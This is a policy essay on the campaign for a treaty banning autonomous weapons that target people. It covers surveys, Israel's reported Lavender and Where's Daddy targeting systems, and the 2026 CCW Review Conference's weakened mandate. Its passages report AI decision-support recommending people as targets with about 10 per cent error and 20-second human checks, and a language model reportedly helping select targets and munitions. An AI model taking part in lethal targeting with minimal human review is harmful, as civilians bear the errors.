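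People who cared more about dignity were less willing to choose the autonomous drone, but this concern also tended to be outweighed when that drone was the safer option. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 per cent thought killing by a program was less ethical. Many people evidently do have a moral objection, as Minor believes, but they seldom think of it as a matter of dignity, and a good number would set it aside to spare civilians.

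The pattern also appears outside the United States. A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China found similar reactions to information about risk in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a 2025 Gallup poll in which Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 per cent to 39, but opinions changed if another country was thought to be working on them.

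The broadest survey is reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system and did not specify whether the "enemy units" were people or vehicles, so the answers cannot show whether the public shares Minor's distinction between them.

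According to Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, it was untested whether digital dehumanisation makes the public more willing to support killing. Lushenko and colleagues had run an experiment on this question with Americans and Israelis, but the article gave no results.

### Software that suggests targets

People can treat others as data without any autonomous weapon. Renic and Schwarz point to the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured success by body counts, and to the later US drone programme. An intelligence source said that, to an analyst, each person hunted with drones was "just a 'selector'". Humans made the decisions in both cases, as they do, at least formally, when an officer approves a target proposed by a decision-support system.

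Israel's use of such software in Gaza is the example Minor cites most often. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch cites its own research, which found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Most of the details about Lavender, the best-known system, come from press reports. Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, collected them in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*.

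By these accounts, developers trained Lavender on data about known militants, and it then scored each Palestinian from 1 to 100 on their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had produced at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The army reportedly widened its definition of a Hamas operative to include police and civil defence workers, the kind of labelling Moyes had warned about. The army also reportedly bombed marked men when a second system, Where's Daddy, signalled that they had gone home to their families.

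One officer described spending 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, and in some cases checking only that the target was male. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. The Israeli military disputed the reports when they appeared in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as tools for analysts.

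The firmest evidence on Iran is the US military's own statement that it used AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Press reports say it also relied on Maven, a Palantir targeting system, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to find priority targets and help select munitions. Human Rights Watch reports that some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths, but does not make that finding itself.

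In the 2021 podcast Minor called target suggestion "hugely problematic" but accepted that it fell outside the proposed treaty, and hoped that a ban on machines targeting people would influence the debate about it. In December 2024 Minor wrote that Israel's systems showed "the devastating impact of digital dehumanization". Even if every state joined and obeyed Minor's treaty, an officer could still approve a suggested name every 20 seconds. Widening the definition of an autonomous weapon would not help much, because a definition covering all software behind an attack would also cover maps and intelligence databases.

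In Geneva on 27 August 2024, Article 36 challenged governments that were promoting the "responsible use" of military AI through a US-led declaration and a summit in South Korea. It proposed that they state their criteria and then declare whether current practice met them. It noted that this practice was not confined to one country. Nearly two years later, Human Rights Watch still found the language of these initiatives high-level and abstract.

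Article 36 then proposed separate rules for AI-based targeting. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states in March to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules were in place. They wrote that those rules should prevent AI targeting systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse to have their personal data used in the systems, and require states to disclose their use of the systems and any resulting harm.

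In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for a moratorium, starting at once, under which armies would stop basing their choice of targets on AI of any kind, generative models included. The moratorium would last until states had introduced safeguards, including requirements that systems run no faster than their users can think and that life-and-death decisions not be automated in practice.

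The two proposals are similar, and both rightly focus on what the officer actually does beyond giving formal approval. But this is hard to write into law. An army can always claim that the software was one source among several, and outsiders cannot easily establish the "primary basis" of a decision. The demand about speed is more promising, because investigators with access to an army's records could count how many targets each officer approved in a day and how long each approval took. Human Rights Watch makes the useful legal argument that an army cannot plead lack of time after choosing a method that leaves no time for checks.

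Some supporters of the software think it could protect civilians. Andersin, though highly critical of Israel's practice, accepts that states could design and use it for that purpose. Guyot and Moyes reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh actual harm. Their reply is fair given the record from Gaza, although a moratorium would also halt any system that did better.

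Public opinion is unlikely to force a decision on the ban. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for future air strikes than with a system that destroys enemy units by itself.

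## Where to negotiate: from Geneva to the General Assembly

Minor argues that neither the duties on human control nor the ban on targeting people can become law through the CCW while any party can veto them. In April 2023 Minor told the House of Lords committee that the CCW would produce no legally or politically binding rules on autonomous weapons, because other states developing the weapons would block them even if Russia did not. Minor urged Britain to support work in the General Assembly. By December 2024 Minor was arguing that negotiations had to start outside the CCW, either in the Assembly or in a standalone process where willing governments call their own conference and set its rules.

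Both routes have worked before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The 1997 landmine treaty came from a standalone process. CCW parties had agreed in 1996 only to restrict mines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately.

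But in 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before armies had adopted them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited this in August 2026 as proof that early action works. The parties needed consensus then too, so the rule alone cannot explain the deadlock over autonomous weapons. Few armies had much at stake in blinding lasers, whereas several of the largest are investing heavily in autonomy. Moving the talks to another forum would remove their governments' veto, but those governments would still have reasons to oppose a ban and could stay out of the treaty.

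### The regional meetings and Vienna

A series of conferences in 2023 and 2024 was meant to help supporters of a treaty build the majority they would need to win a vote. Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and adopted the Belén Communiqué, committing themselves to work for a treaty. Two months later, Minor described it as "one political foundation for work ahead". That September, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) met in Trinidad and Tobago and adopted a declaration that also supported a treaty. The Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific states in December, which ended without a comparable declaration. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS met in Sierra Leone and adopted the Freetown Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument.

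These meetings included governments that had mostly been absent from the Geneva talks. Minor pointed out that many Caribbean and Pacific states have no diplomats in Geneva or never joined the CCW, although both regions had shown a strong interest in regulation.

Austria then invited governments from all regions to a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, which ended with a summary by its Austrian chair rather than a negotiated text. In *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Minor (2024) told delegates that states already broadly agreed on what the weapons were and what the rules should look like. Minor asked willing states to take concrete steps towards negotiations in a forum that "a highly militarised minority" could not block, and asked governments worried about ethics and bias to back the ban on weapons that target people. Minor also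 repeated the warning about leaving norms to the states that use the weapons.

Minor overstated the agreement on definitions, since in September 2026 delegations were still arguing over how to describe the weapons. Most governments were also not ready to take the concrete steps requested. Eight months later Minor acknowledged that states ranged from "cautious to the extremely resistant" about taking talks outside the CCW.

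### Counting supporters

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged governments to negotiate a treaty and finish it by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. Two sets of figures help show how close governments came to doing so: the votes on the General Assembly's yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

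| Date | Votes for the Assembly's resolution | States ready to negotiate on the rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | |
| December 2024 | 166 | |
| September 2025 | | 42 |
| November 2025 | 156 (committee) | 46 |
| March 2026 | | over 70 |
| September 2026 | | 76 |
| October 2026 | 163 (committee) | |

The General Assembly votes are less impressive than they look. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 votes in favour a record, with 3 states against and 15 abstaining. But governments vote on these resolutions first in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where the 2024 text received 161 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the total rose because five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes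 in the full Assembly. Support in the committee went from 161 to 156 to 163 over three years, which is high but flat.

Voting yes also committed governments to very little. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, and in 2024 they approved two days of informal talks in New York. Minor wrote that opponents had pushed together to keep the talks that short, presumably because they feared a process they could not veto. At the talks in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 states in favour of a treaty, so some 40 of the 166 had voted yes without calling for one. The campaign asked for another meeting and a resolution setting the goal of negotiating in 2026. The Assembly passed a third resolution that autumn but did not open negotiations.

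The figures on the right of the table are smaller but more significant, because they count governments that endorsed a particular text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them in November. The group passed 70 during a single week of talks in March 2026, when a number of African states signed up together, as WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported. However, the 42 had said they wanted negotiations "within the CCW", the forum Minor had wanted them to leave.

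### Minor's return to the CCW

Minor's emphasis changed accordingly. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), Minor wrote that the goal of a treaty was "ultimately more important than the forum", and that states could choose to open negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. But the convention's parties had struggled to find anyone to chair their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Minor saw this as part of a deliberate effort to undermine the CCW and called on states to resist it.

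In its August 2026 briefing, the campaign asked governments first for a CCW mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year. If the parties could not agree on one, it wanted willing states to negotiate by another route.

Minor was probably following the governments here, since a campaign cannot convene a treaty conference and the states most willing to negotiate had said where they wanted to do it. The Geneva talks had also turned out better than Minor expected. In December 2024 Minor had thought it highly likely that little of the useful work would survive the search for consensus. The expert group's final report, adopted in September 2026, did lose a good deal. Human Rights Watch listed cuts to references to the weapons' design and development, to ethical considerations and to international law beyond the law of war. But the report kept its description of the weapons and the link between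 human control and legal compliance.

The risk was further delay. After the previous Review Conference failed in 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, published a campaign press release stating that "the stage is now set for an external process", but five years later nobody had started one. Minor had warned in 2024 that the parties could go on renewing their discussions "under different guises indefinitely".

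### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) came to the Review Conference proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

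The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of one, as it reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

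The fullest account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and is openly critical of the outcome. According to this account, diplomats weakened the mandate in stages:

1. Early in the week, most states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
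3. On Friday afternoon negotiators discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, a term few of them seemed to understand.
4. At about two on Saturday morning they considered a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.
5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

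Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States, but all the objections described from the last night came from Russia. In *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026), however, Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

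The 128 parties will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" until 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. That would resemble the two-tier approach, but the parties removed the wording for it from the mandate. They would also need consensus to turn the result into a binding protocol, so any party could still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The campaign called the mandate watered down, and news reports quoted its executive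 director, Nicole van Rooijen, not Minor.

The conference bore out Minor's 2023 prediction, even though support for negotiations had grown greatly since then. But the states that wanted a treaty could also have vetoed the last draft. With the expert group's existing mandate about to run out, they would then have had a strong reason to start negotiations elsewhere. Instead they made one concession after another. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven countries behind the original proposal. Consensus gave Russia the power to block an agreement, but the majority's reluctance to leave without one made that power much more effective.

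Supporters had no immediate alternative in the General Assembly. Its disarmament committee had approved the fourth resolution on 29 October, more than two weeks before the conference opened, so the vote could not have been a response to the conference's failure. Supporters would need a new resolution to start negotiations in the Assembly, and the committee does not normally meet again until autumn 2027.

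### The Article 8 route

The August briefing had described a way to start negotiations within the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties whether they want a conference to consider it. If a majority agree (currently at least 65 of the 128), the Secretary-General must convene one. Every state may attend, including those outside the CCW.

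Of the 76 states ready to negotiate in September 2026, 70 were parties to the convention, which on paper is five more votes than Article 8 requires. The campaign's August briefing had counted only 66, a margin of one. Even with the larger margin, the proposal would fail if six of the 70 were reluctant to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and judging by the November conference, there may well be six. Some will also want to see whether the new mandate works before they try anything else.

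The briefing does not explain how such a conference would adopt a protocol, and the treaty's wording is a problem for Minor's side. Article 8 provides that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that any protocol also requires consensus. Supporters could reply that the article does not mention consensus and that a conference can set its own rules of procedure. No precedent settles the point, because the CCW's later protocols were adopted at review conferences and regular meetings of the parties.

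If Russia's reading prevailed, a majority could open the negotiations, but any state could block the result, including states outside the CCW, which would take part fully. Article 8 is therefore a good way to get past the November deadlock, but it may not lead to a treaty. The General Assembly and a standalone conference are safer in this respect because the states that convene them can provide for voting from the start.

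### A treaty without the major powers

Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out of any treaty that others wrote over their objections. These states are among the most likely to use the weapons, so critics can fairly ask what such a treaty would change. Minor answered in 2023 that clear rules give everyone a reference point even if the major military powers do not take part. But Minor accepted in 2024 that an effective treaty needs at least some of the countries with military interests in autonomy, and that its supporters still have to win them over.

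The landmine treaty is the best test of Minor's idea that a treaty can influence states outside it. More than 160 states have joined, although the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never did. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly disappeared, and the United States barely used them for decades after the Gulf War of 1991. But American forces also had other weapons and little need for mines, so the treaty does not fully explain this restraint. By 2024, Russia had laid mines in Ukraine on an enormous scale. That year, when Ukraine was short of ways to slow Russian infantry, the United States supplied it with anti-personnel mines, even though Ukraine was a party to the treaty.

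Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty. All five border Russia, and Al-Monitor (2026) linked the European withdrawals to Russian threats. They are a small share of the membership, but they left because a hostile neighbour had never accepted the ban, as critics would predict. In March, the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, mentioned the withdrawals as part of the difficult setting for an agreement on autonomous weapons. He also described a breakaway treaty as a risk, whereas Minor sees it as the fallback.

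A country such as Poland would have less reason to leave the treaty Minor proposes than to leave the landmine treaty, which required it to give up a weapon completely. Under Minor's rules, it could keep the tank-seeking munition described earlier, with limits on where and for how long the munition searched. The ban on weapons that target people would be the part most likely to make countries leave, because it would take away a whole class of weapon that an enemy might still use.

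Shame would also put less pressure on governments outside the treaty than it did with mines. Mines stay in the ground, and doctors and deminers can show the public the harm they cause. A drone strike seldom leaves such clear evidence of how the target was chosen, so a government that denied using a banned weapon would be hard to contradict.

The treaty would have more influence on states between its champions and its fiercest opponents. Minor told the Lords committee that earlier British governments had resisted new weapons treaties but changed course once others began negotiating. The treaty could also affect manufacturers in countries that refused to join. An army bound by the treaty could not lawfully use a loitering munition without understanding what would trigger the weapon, so a company that wanted to sell to that army would have to disclose what besides the intended targets matches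 the target profile. The pressure on manufacturers would depend on how many of their customers joined.
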